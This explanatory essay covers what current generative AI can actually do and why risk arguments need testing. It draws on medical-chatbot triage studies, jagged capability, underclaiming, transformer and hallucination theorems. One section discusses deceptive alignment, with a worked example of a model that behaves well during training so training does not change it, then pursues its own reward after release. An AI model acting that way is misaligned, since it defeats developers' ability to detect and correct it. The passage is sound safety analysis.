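# What Current Generative AI Can Do in Practice, and Why Arguments About Its Risks Depend on Knowing

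## Capability, performance and risk

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or computer code from patterns learned in existing data. Its best-known form is the large language model, which works mainly with text and powers chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People disagree sharply about how dangerous these systems are. Much of the disagreement is about the factual question of whether a current model can do what a particular warning or reassurance assumes it can.

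### Where a model's abilities come from

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, they feed a very large body of text through a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. An algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections so that the network gets better at predicting the next piece of text. In post-training, developers refine the network with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

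Developers choose a model's data, network size and rewards, and they aim at some skills, such as mathematics and programming, but nobody lists in advance everything the finished model will be able to do. Developers have to test the model to learn whether it can also tell an asthma attack from a panic attack, and users continue to discover what it can and cannot do after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why models acquire new capabilities. This applies most of all to frontier models, the most capable models at a given date.

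Few people use a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. A scaffold, or harness, is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated turns. An agent is a model that uses a scaffold to take many steps towards a goal by itself. What a model can do depends partly on the software around it, so a finding about a model may not hold for a product built on it, and a finding about a product may not hold for the underlying model.

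### Capability, propensity and risk

A capability is something a model can be made to do in a stated setup, whether or not it does so by default. Performance is what the model did on a particular occasion, such as a run of a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule). A model that completes a task in a fair test can do that task in that setup, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the tester may have prompted it badly or withheld a tool it needed. Testers try to rule out the second explanation through elicitation, which means using better prompts, tools, repeated tries or further training to get the model's best performance.

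A model's propensity is its tendency to behave in a certain way when nobody steers it to. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a paper on abilities that current tests miss, has an example of a model that was capable of checking its work but had no propensity to do so. The model failed several times while working on a chess endgame. It could have checked whether the positions it proposed were valid by writing a few lines of code with a chess library it had already loaded, but it did not.

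Risk is different because it is not a property of the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, in defining risk by the probability and severity of harm. Both depend on who uses the model, for what, and what safeguards there are against mistakes. They also depend on what people would have done without the model. This comparison is called uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise use.

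### A medical chatbot, premise by premise

The patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked the misuse of chatbots first on its 2026 list of health technology hazards. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* describes a case in which ECRI asked a chatbot whether a return electrode, the pad that carries current back out of the body during electrosurgery, could go over the patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot said it could. Following this advice would put a patient at risk of burns.

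One wrong answer is a long way from the general claim that a medical chatbot will lead patients into dangerous decisions. That claim draws on four premises:

- The chatbot gives wrong advice even when it has the relevant facts. This is about capability.
- Patients leave out facts that matter, and the chatbot does not ask for them. This is about people, and about the chatbot's propensity to ask.
- Patients act on the answer. This is about people.
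- Nobody catches the mistake in time. This is about institutions.

The claim does not need all four. Bad advice can come from ignorance on the model's side or from a poor description on the patient's, and either is enough. But the patient must then act on the advice, and every check must fail. (The risk models that AI developers draw up for weapons and cyberattacks are more formal versions of the same exercise.)

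A study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* is the most widely reported evidence that chatbots make medical errors. It tested triage, the decision about how soon and where a patient needs care. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a later triage test, the study found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were, and recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of cases that patients could have managed at home. Underrating an emergency matters much more in a judgement of risk because it can be fatal, while the more frequent error usually leads to an unnecessary visit.

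Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) challenge the emergency figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The figure rests on 33 wrong answers out of 64, from four written cases in 16 variants each. Two cases were of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. The chatbot had to answer with a single letter from A to D and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave one variant of each case to six frontier models. With the original prompt, the models under-rated the urgency in 17% of answers. When the cases read like a patient's own message and the models could answer in prose, the rate rose to 50%. However, all the prose answers counted as failures told the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring scale placed one step below going to the emergency department.

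The replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues does not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which they could not test because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. ECRI's warning does not bear directly on ChatGPT Health either. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI tested only general chatbots and left out dedicated health products. The three pieces of evidence therefore concern three different things, although they all seem to be about "medical chatbots". The replication does establish that 51.6% is not a stable measure of how often models in general miss an emergency.

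If models do recognise emergencies when somebody lays out the facts, the capability premise is false and the warning loses its simplest support. The warning still holds, though, because patients seldom lay out the facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's first account and a case that a clinician could judge. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, diagnoses based on the referral letter and history alone matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. The paper also cites a randomised study in which models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while members of the public using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

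Whether a chatbot takes a medical history depends largely on its propensity to ask questions, since any current model is capable of asking them. *CARE-Bench* includes a case in which a user writes only that they feel dizzy. The chatbot should respond with one well-aimed question. It did ask that question, but at the very end of its reply, where a dizzy person might never get to it. A developer could probably fix this through post-training or product design, without teaching the model any more medicine.

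The best evidence on whether patients act on the answers is a poll of 1,343 American adults conducted in February and March by KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation. It found that 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year, and 16% had used it to help decide whether to seek medical care. Among those who asked about physical health, 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who asked about mental health. Many people evidently do not follow up, which matters because with prompt follow-up a wrong answer would mostly just delay care, and would be dangerous only when hours matter. The poll does not show how many of them were harmed, because it counts a person who rightly stayed at home with a cold the same as one who ignored an infection.

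In the same poll, about one user in five gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking AI, and nearly as many said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Their realistic alternative may be a search engine or nothing at all, so even a mediocre chatbot could leave them better off. A risk claim that compares the chatbot with a good doctor does not account for this possible uplift.

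Checks vary more than anything else on the list. Digital Trends' *Getting health advice from AI chatbots comes with a problem*, a report on a paper in *Nature Health*, describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to cut chloride from his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and ended up in hospital with hallucinations and paranoia. Neither his doctors nor any regulator could see the conversation, so they could not establish what ChatGPT had told him. In India, the non-profit Noora Health runs a message service for new mothers and their families in which an automated system flags possible emergencies and nurses can see and override the flags. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) reports that the current version has handled 152,421 queries and flagged 28,535 of them, with 17.8% over-escalation and no increase in missed emergencies. These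 figures come from the service's own staff, but the service can at least count its errors. The same model would pose a larger risk in a consumer chat window that nobody monitors, even though its capability would be the same.

### Uneven capability

Success on hard cases doesn't show that a model can handle easy ones, because models' capability is uneven, or "jagged", a term that *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. A model can beat experts on one task and fail another that looks easier. With people, success on hard tasks is mostly a good guide to success on easier ones. A cardiologist, for example, can be trusted to take a pulse.

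Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 does very well on leaderboards for reasoning and coding, but it solved only 3.5% of the 85 visual puzzles in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026). Five of the puzzles ask for the number of separate regions in a picture, and Fable 5 got none of them right. The best of the six models tested, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of the full set. Three people averaged 96.1%. Three is a small sample, but the gap is too large to be explained by who they were. The models also solved largely different puzzles, so one model's weaknesses are a poor guide to another's.

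Nobody can fully explain why AI competence is so uneven. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* studies the question with an artificial task in which one calculation depends on an earlier one. A network that learned the later calculation learned the earlier one only in patches, and these gaps accounted for part of its mistakes. Researchers rarely know what the intermediate steps are in a large model, so they cannot yet check whether the same thing happens there. Particular failures may vanish with the next release, as *Cognitive Dark Matter* acknowledges of its own chess example. Its more lasting point is that human intuitions about how skill carries over from one task to another are badly wrong for AI.

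A medical chatbot with a high average score on written cases may still fail on particular conditions, or on particular ways of describing them, and the patient cannot tell which. The central claim of *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) is that what people gain from a model depends both on its average quality and on whether they can find the areas where it is reliable. The model's own confidence is little help in finding them. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) supplied all the clinical facts in each message, and so tested knowledge alone. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of the answers that had a rating, including all 23 in which they judged an emergency to be less urgent than it was.

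### Which evidence answers which question

The premises differ in kind, so no single test can settle a claim like this one. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among the large AI developers, reports that automated tests are quick but often give only partial insight into what a model can do, while studies with human participants take longer and give better evidence about real-world risk. Results also depend on who the human judges are. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a study of how to evaluate patient-facing triage tools, clinicians and lay people rated how the tools dealt with patients, and their ratings hardly agreed. The lay raters were healthy graduate students, so older or ill people might differ from the clinicians in other ways.

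| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | For the medical chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and forecast | What should one expect, given how models work and how they have improved so far? | Will next year's models miss fewer emergencies? |
| Benchmark | How does a model score on fixed tasks, compared with other models? | How many written emergencies does it recognise? |
| Elicitation experiment | How far does the result move with better prompts, tools or training? | Does it do better when it may ask questions? |
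| Trial on real work | Can the model do a job to the standard that the job requires? | Can it sort a clinic's incoming messages? |
| Experiment with users | Do people do better with the model than without it? | Do patients choose the right level of care more often than with a search engine? |
| Usage data and incidents | What do people use the model for, and what has gone wrong? | What do patients ask, and which harms have come to light? |

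## The argument that theory alone cannot settle present-day questions

If people could work out from theory what a model can do, they would not need the slower and more expensive kinds of evidence. The argument that they cannot has four steps:

1. Claims about the risks of today's models contain premises about what those models can do.
2. Nobody can reliably derive those premises from a model's architecture (the layout of its network), from its training objective (the score that training tries to improve), or from analogy with people.
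3. A false premise misdirects effort, whether it puts a model's ability too high or too low.
4. People who make or dispute such claims should therefore test the models, either before they theorise or alongside.

Anthropic, which builds frontier models, makes a version of this case in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It holds that science and engineering rarely progress quickly without close contact with the thing under study, and that the range of possible AI systems, failures and remedies is too large to explore through theory alone. It still sees a role for theory, which it expects good experiments to improve.

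The argument depends most on its second step. If that step were false, a good theorist could supply the missing facts, and testing would only be a way of checking them. The first step is close to true by definition, except for conditional warnings, which describe what would follow if some future system could plan over months or deceive its makers. These warnings assume nothing about present models, so testing a present model cannot directly refute them.

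The four steps support only the modest claim that theory alone cannot settle questions about present systems. People who accept this claim often go on to assume a stronger one, that tests of present systems are informative about future ones.

### What a model's design leaves open

Some premises about what a system can do follow from its design. For example, a chatbot with no connection to a hospital's computers cannot look up how many beds are free tonight. But few of the premises people argue about are this simple.

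Two older language models show how little a model's architecture can reveal about what it can do. BERT came out in 2018, and DeBERTa is a later model with nearly the same architecture. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) compares their results on a test of common sense in which the model has to work out what a pronoun refers to. BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa got 96% right, a difference nobody could have predicted from the architectures alone.

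Arguments from the training objective have a similar weakness. In the best known, the language researchers Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, because it never encounters the things that words refer to. Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, accepts this under some definitions of "meaning" but points out that it cannot be used to predict how well a model will do on tasks that take place entirely in language. Under Bender and Koller's definition, a translation program has not learned meaning even if it has built a rich internal picture of the world from text and uses it to translate. Their argument also does not cover models that learn from images as well as text.

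Some researchers have cited Bender and Koller's impossibility argument as if it described a fault in particular models. In one of Bowman's examples, a 2021 paper cites the argument and then proposes a new training technique as a remedy. A model trained this way would still learn from text alone, so if the argument applied to performance, the remedy could not work.

Scaling laws are the best counterexample to the second step. These formulas relate a model's size, data and computing power to its error in predicting text. Anthropic cites them as a reason to expect rapid progress, and they do allow a kind of prediction. But researchers obtained them by fitting curves to experiments, so they still depend on tests. Bowman also notes that their successes up to 2021 mostly concerned prediction error, which is hard to translate into particular skills. A developer might know that the next model will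 predict text better without knowing whether it will recognise a diabetic emergency.

Analogy with people is the weakest of the three, because models' abilities are so uneven. In *Anchor Weights for ML*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt assigns weights to different guides to the future of AI according to how far he trusts them. He gives current machine learning a 4 and humans a 0.3. These figures are only his rough judgement, but the gap is large for someone who takes speculative risks seriously.

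The second step therefore holds for most of the premises that matter, with exceptions where the design plainly rules something out.

### Errors in both directions

Overrating a model is harmful. A hospital that believes the publicity may give a chatbot a job it cannot do, and safety researchers may spend years on a problem that never arises. Anthropic gives the example of researchers who long assumed, on theoretical grounds, that neural networks might get stuck on poor solutions during training. Meanwhile, theory gave them little warning of adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network fail.

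In his paper, Bowman argues that underrating a model, which he calls "underclaiming", is no safer than overrating it. His main examples are of researchers who treat the failures of old models as limits of new ones.

In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang studied a reading test in which a system answers questions about a short passage. They used a simple program to alter the passages in ways that would not fool a person. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019, a newer model called XLNet scored 69 on that version, which cut the error rate roughly in half. The 2017 result was sound, but the field had already surpassed the systems it described when an award-winning 2020 paper cited it to support a claim about how "current deep learning systems" behave.

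In his other example, Bowman took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 language-technology conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. Anyone surveying the literature then would have compared the strengths of the newest models with the weaknesses of their predecessors. The same gap today would mean judging the models of 2026 by those of 2023.

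Bowman acknowledges that slow analysis can be legitimate, because careful work takes time and older models make it easier to reproduce earlier effects. He proposes that anyone who describes a model's failure should state what kind of model it was, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the testers set out to trick it or a similar model. He asks less of people who report successes because developers have reason to repeat those, but not failures, in the next generation of models.

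Bowman attributes much of underclaiming to a well-meant reaction against hype. When he shared a draft on an online forum, one reader objected that academics underclaim even in fields with no hype, and that a researcher with a new method gains by making existing ones look bad. Another reader gave the example of Delphi, a system for moral judgements. Its makers reported 91% accuracy, against 52% for the language model GPT-3. With a better prompt and a few examples, GPT-3 reached about 84%. Review papers can also repeat an outdated claim simply because their authors copied an older description. Bowman conceded that his account was too charitable to some researchers.

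The reader is probably right about many of the cases. That doesn't make the false claims true, but it affects the remedy. An appeal to scientific caution will not persuade someone who benefits from a weak comparison, but a reporting rule that peer reviewers enforce could work whatever the motive.

Bowman argues that underclaiming makes warnings less credible and leads governments and researchers to prepare too late for more capable systems. For example, a company might use a language model to screen job applications, and researchers might tell it that such models do not understand language. If the company can see that the model does what it wants, it has little reason to believe the same researchers when they add that the model is biased, even if they are right. Bowman does not document a case like this, so the loss of credibility is plausible but unproven. It is still a good reason for critics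 of AI to want accurate claims about its capabilities, including those that make the technology look impressive.

### Failures that no existing system shows

Testing is also limited, because testers can only examine systems that exist and have to know what to look for. Steinhardt makes this point in his essay series *More Is Different for AI* (2022), which contrasts two approaches to AI safety. The "Engineering" approach extrapolates from problems in existing systems, while the "Philosophy" approach reasons about very advanced systems, often through thought experiments.

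Steinhardt leans towards the engineering approach but thinks most machine-learning researchers neglect the philosophical one. Larger systems have repeatedly shown abilities that nobody designed into them, so extrapolation will miss some changes. He expects that some important failures will not appear in any existing system and may then develop too quickly for people to wait and see. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) offers imagined cases as a guide alongside existing systems and humans. He gives them half the weight he gives current machine learning.

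His main example is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training and differently afterwards. *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, another essay in the series, works through it. At each step of training the model takes an action, the developer's reward function scores the action, and an algorithm adjusts the model to raise its future scores. Now suppose that the model is a perfect optimiser with a different reward function of its own, *R*. At each step it chooses the action that maximises

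*R*₀ + γ*R*₁ + γ²*R*₂ + …

where *R*₀ is the reward now, *R*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is just below 1, so later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

If the model pursues *R* straight away, it scores low and training changes it. If it does what the developer wants until training ends, training leaves it unchanged, and it can pursue *R* after release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training lasts 100 steps, use lasts a million, and the model gains one point for each step on which it pursues *R*. Ignoring the small discount, it gives up at most 100 points by waiting and gains up to a million. If it waits, a developer who judges it by its behaviour in training will see nothing wrong.

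Steinhardt does not think things will happen exactly like this. It is unclear why a model would come to maximise a reward function, and most agents, including people, do not. A model also probably learns what its developers want before it learns to make long-term plans, and complicated stories about the future are almost always wrong. He is still far from reassured, because a deceptive model and a well-behaved one can both score perfectly in training, so the training objective does not determine which of them a developer will get.

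The modest claim survives this objection, which shows that behavioural tests can also fall short but not that theory can replace them. The conclusion about deception follows from the assumption of a perfect optimiser, and only research on actual models can establish whether any of them comes close to being one. Similarly, the philosopher of science John Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that thought experiments are arguments and can yield no more knowledge of nature than their assumptions already contain.

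Thought experiments are more useful for deciding what to test. After working through a thought experiment about deceptive alignment, Steinhardt became more interested in examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers. He also wanted to look for cases in which larger models behave worse in unfamiliar situations, although the evidence he had at the time suggested the opposite. In an earlier essay, Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), he had named automated cyberattacks and deceptive machines as risks to prepare for, although he admitted that they seemed remote from the machine learning of the day. A tester who looked only at the common failures of 2021 would have had little reason to test for either.

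Steinhardt's comparison with the first nuclear reactor illustrates how the two approaches can work together. He writes that a pile of uranium 56 layers high would do nothing, while an uncontrolled pile of 57 layers would kill everyone nearby. Trial and error up to layer 56 would have wrongly suggested that adding another layer was safe. The physicist Enrico Fermi had a theory for estimating the threshold, instruments for measuring how close he was, and cadmium rods for slowing the reaction. AI researchers don't yet have an equivalent of any of these.

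One reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden changes came from watching real systems, and asked whether the philosophical approach had ever predicted anything better. Steinhardt replied that researchers should use both approaches, and that he was not claiming the philosophical one was superior. He thought a 95% to 5% split between them, in either direction, would be unjustifiable.

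### From present systems to future ones

The strong claim needs separate support, because a finding about one generation of models may not hold for the next. Bowman's examples also illustrate this risk, with researchers attributing the failures of earlier models to later ones that had largely overcome them.

Steinhardt still defends the strong claim, arguing in *More Is Different for AI* that empirical findings generalise surprisingly far. His clearest case is adversarial examples. Researchers discovered them in 2013, and he knew of no later neural network without them, despite large changes in how developers train networks. He also points to mid-twentieth-century biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria. Some colleagues thought these viruses were too simple to be informative, but the work helped found molecular biology, and much of it turned out to apply to humans.

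The biological comparison is weaker than it looks. All life on Earth shares a common ancestry, whereas future AI systems may have little in common with present ones. The biologists also already knew a good deal about the human body. One reader pointed out that alien scientists who had seen only bacteria might conclude that the intelligent inhabitants of Earth reproduce by dividing in two. Steinhardt replies to the first point that people usually recognise the mechanism behind a general finding only in hindsight. That is fair, but it does not help anyone decide in advance which findings will carry over.

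A more radical objection is that current AI provides almost no evidence about the systems that matter most. Those who hold this view say the gravest warnings have always been about systems that can model the world and carry out plans as people do, but with greater ability and different values, and not about language models. Their evidence that such systems could be dangerous is people, who deceive one another, fight bitterly over small differences in values, and get better at both as they become more intelligent.

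On this view, if researchers examine a language model and find no sign of hidden plans, they have shown that the model is not in the dangerous class but have learned nothing about the systems that are. Both are called "AI", but so are the computer-controlled opponents in video games of the early 2000s, and studying those would not explain how a language model works.

The objection also concerns complacency. If language models are safe because they cannot pursue long-term plans of their own, that inability also makes them less useful, and developers are trying to remove it. A researcher might correctly conclude that today's models are harmless, make what looks like a small change to the design, and still think of the result as a language model. The evidence of safety would no longer apply, and people might not notice.

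Critics agree that the good behaviour of ordinary chatbots is weak evidence about much more powerful systems, but researchers can do more than observe chatbots. Anthropic, for example, proposes to deliberately train traits such as deception into small models, so that it can study how they arise before they appear in a model capable of doing harm. Critics also dispute the comparison with humans. Most people care about others, and humanity has not destroyed itself, so the same comparison could support a reassuring conclusion. The strength of such an analogy depends on the evidence that the same mechanism is at work in both humans and AI.

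The two camps disagree mostly about whether dangerous systems will be developed from today's models. If developers build them by giving language models better scaffolds and more training, researchers testing current models are already studying an early version of those systems. If dangerous systems require a fundamentally new design, much less of that research will carry over. Nobody can settle this yet, so the strong claim deserves less confidence than the modest one and has to be supported finding by finding.

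The objection also assumes that language models cannot plan towards hidden goals. That was easier to believe when most of them were chatbots than it is now that some work as agents. Only tests can show whether it is still true, so even people who reject the strong claim need the modest one.

### Who benefits from the argument

The empirical argument is convenient for companies that want to build frontier models. If safety research depends on access to the most capable systems, a company can present building them as part of its safety work.

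Anthropic acknowledges that an empirical approach to safety does not by itself require frontier models, since researchers might learn enough from smaller ones. It gives four reasons to think smaller models are not enough. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as "debate", in which models argue against each other to help a human judge. Researchers also need to see how safety properties change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of the danger.

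All four reasons assume that what people learn from one generation will help with the next, so they rely on the strong claim. Anthropic acknowledges that safety research of this kind could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, and that its work on AI development may have biased its expectation of rapid progress. A company's interest in a conclusion is a reason to want evidence from someone else as well, though it does not make the conclusion false.

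A former AI strategy researcher writes in *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more* (2022) that he gave up strategy work because every paper rested on guesses about what advanced AI would look like, and one wrong guess could make a whole paper worthless. He argues that making AI more capable now would give safety researchers more time with systems that resemble the ones they worry about.

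One reply was that this works only if faster research now leads to more gradual progress later. Otherwise, the deadline comes sooner and safety researchers lose several years of work. Another commenter compared ten years of work, with the right kind of system available only for the last two, with six years in which it is available throughout. Which is better depends on how much researchers can achieve without the system, and the commenters disagreed about that. Several also doubted that most capabilities research produces the right sort of knowledge. Learning only that a new system performs better than expected teaches researchers much less than measuring what happens inside it.

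The modest claim does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, because it calls for tests of models that already exist. There would still be plenty to learn about them if nobody built another frontier model. Anthropic says that some of this research requires more than ordinary access through an online interface, and gives that as a reason to develop models itself. It is an equally good reason for companies to give outside researchers deeper access to their existing models.

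## How predictions made without testing have fared

Later models have confirmed some predictions about what language models can and cannot do and refuted others. The predictions that looked most secure were mathematical theorems. These theorems have held up, but people have often applied them to systems that do not meet their assumptions.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a fixed number of layers to produce one new token. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a longer input increases the amount of computation but not the number of sequential steps.

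This matters for problems in which each step depends on the last. Suppose someone shuffles five cups, two at a time, and asks for the final order. The puzzle is an example of a finite-state machine, which reads symbols one by one and moves between a fixed number of states. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, summarise earlier proofs that a transformer that has to answer immediately cannot simulate every such machine, or always tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. Better training would not help, because the proofs hold for any connection strengths. However, they depend on the widely believed but unproven conjecture that these problems lie outside TC⁰, a class of highly parallel problems.

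Merrill and Sabharwal's own theorems are about what changes when the model writes intermediate tokens before it answers, a "chain of thought". The model reads back what it has written, so the text serves as memory and each new token adds a step in sequence. For an input of length *n* and *t*(*n*) written steps, they prove that

TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*)

The middle term is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with that many written steps. It includes everything that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about that many steps. It includes no problem that needs more memory than the term on the right allows.

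| Written steps for an input of length *n* | Problems within reach |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which probably exclude the five cups |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at most, and probably still not the one-way network |
| About *n* | Every finite-state machine, including the five cups |
| About *n*² | The one-way network as well |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in such a time |

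The single-pass limit rules out a transformer that gets every length right, but it doesn't specify the length at which mistakes begin, so we can't use it to predict that a particular model will fail on twenty swaps, or even two hundred. It also covers only models that answer immediately. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal cited experiments in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed at problems of this kind. From late 2024, developers released "reasoning models", trained to write long chains of thought before answering. The theorem still holds, but anyone who had taken it as a limit on all language models was soon wrong.

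The positive results are limited too. They prove that suitable connection strengths exist in a somewhat idealised transformer, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that the longest chains would probably need too much computation to be practical. Still, this is some of the more successful theoretical work. It identified the kind of problem on which written steps should help most, and it treated the number of steps as a resource, like time or memory. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related proof by Li and colleagues that a chain of thought lets a model with few layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need many more layers. But experimenters had found that written steps helped before anyone proved why.

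### Two theorems about hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a model as a computer program that answers every question, and the truth as a function *f* that gives the one correct answer to each. The model hallucinates if it ever differs from *f*. Their proof has three steps:

1. List the models in some class as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and list all possible questions as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on.
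2. Choose *f* so that the correct answer to *s*₀ differs from the answer *h*₀ gives, the correct answer to *s*₁ differs from the answer *h*₁ gives, and so on down the list.
3. Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question.

With a small change, the correct answer to each question is chosen to differ from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

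The proof works by defining the correct answers after the models, so that the models get them wrong. It shows that no training method can handle every conceivable set of correct answers, which is also true of any other computer program that always answers. The proof leaves open whether the facts people ask about in practice would make models fail in this way.

A model can also err on infinitely many possible questions and still rarely err in practice, as Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Suppose that half of all the questions people ask are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three, and so on, and that a model errs on every question of more than 20 words. It errs on infinitely many possible questions, but on only about one in a million of those that people ask. Suzuki and colleagues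 prove that, with good enough data and a suitable training method, the probability of hallucination can be as small as one likes. Their proof does not show that any developer has enough data, but it does mean that when a real model hallucinates too often, the cause is its data or its training, not the theorem that hallucination is inevitable.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to a system that can get facts from a database or a search engine, as ChatGPT already could when they wrote, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also claim, as a direct corollary, that nobody can use a language model for safety-critical decisions without such aids or human control. This may be sensible advice, but it does not follow from the theorem, which contains no error rate. Whether to use a model for such decisions depends on how often it is wrong about the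 questions it will face.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, do derive a rate, though only for a base model, which is a model after pre-training and before post-training. They start from the observation that any model that generates statements can also serve as a judge of them. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the judge often goes wrong, the model must often generate errors:

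err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_iiv is the judge's error rate on a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong. δ measures miscalibration, here the difference between the probabilities that the model and the training data give to the statements the judge accepts. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better by rescaling its probabilities.

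Birthdays are the clearest application. They follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not seen, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on facts like these should be at least about as high as the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once in a sample to estimate how much was missing from the sample.

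This is a real prediction about base models, but it sets no minimum hallucination rate for a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a table of questions and answers or with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They blame the persistence of hallucination after post-training largely on how developers score models. A random guess at a birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model that it loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises its expected score only if its chance of being right is above *t*. At *t* = 0.9, it loses nine points for a mistake.

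Definitions differ even within this literature. *Innovation* (2026) uses an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which does not distinguish true statements from false ones. Under it, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a correct one. A proof that this kind of "hallucination" is unavoidable would not be a reason to distrust a model's factual claims.

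*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions that penalises guessing. Models have no search tools and are told to answer only if they are confident. A right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, so a model that declines every question scores zero. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, answered 36% of the questions correctly and scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% correctly but scored well below zero, because it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest instead of declining.

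Scores have since risen a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra now leads with 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 67%. Fable 5.1 scores 43 overall, so it must answer about 24% of the questions wrongly. That is roughly seven in ten of the questions it does not get right, compared with about half for Claude 4.1 Opus. The newer model therefore scores higher because it answers more questions correctly, even though it is less likely to decline the rest. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest hallucination rate on the board, at 1%. A model can achieve such a rate by declining almost every question, so a low rate does not show that it can answer many correctly. These results fit the view of Kalai and colleagues that hallucination depends heavily on how readily a model guesses, but they do not prove that benchmark scoring is the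 cause.

### The octopus and the bear

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on text cannot, in principle, learn meaning, and illustrates the argument with a story that includes predictions. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict one speaker's replies without ever seeing the things they talk about. It then cuts the cable and impersonates that speaker.

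The octopus does well at small talk. When the other islander describes how to build a coconut catapult, it gets by with vague praise. But when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

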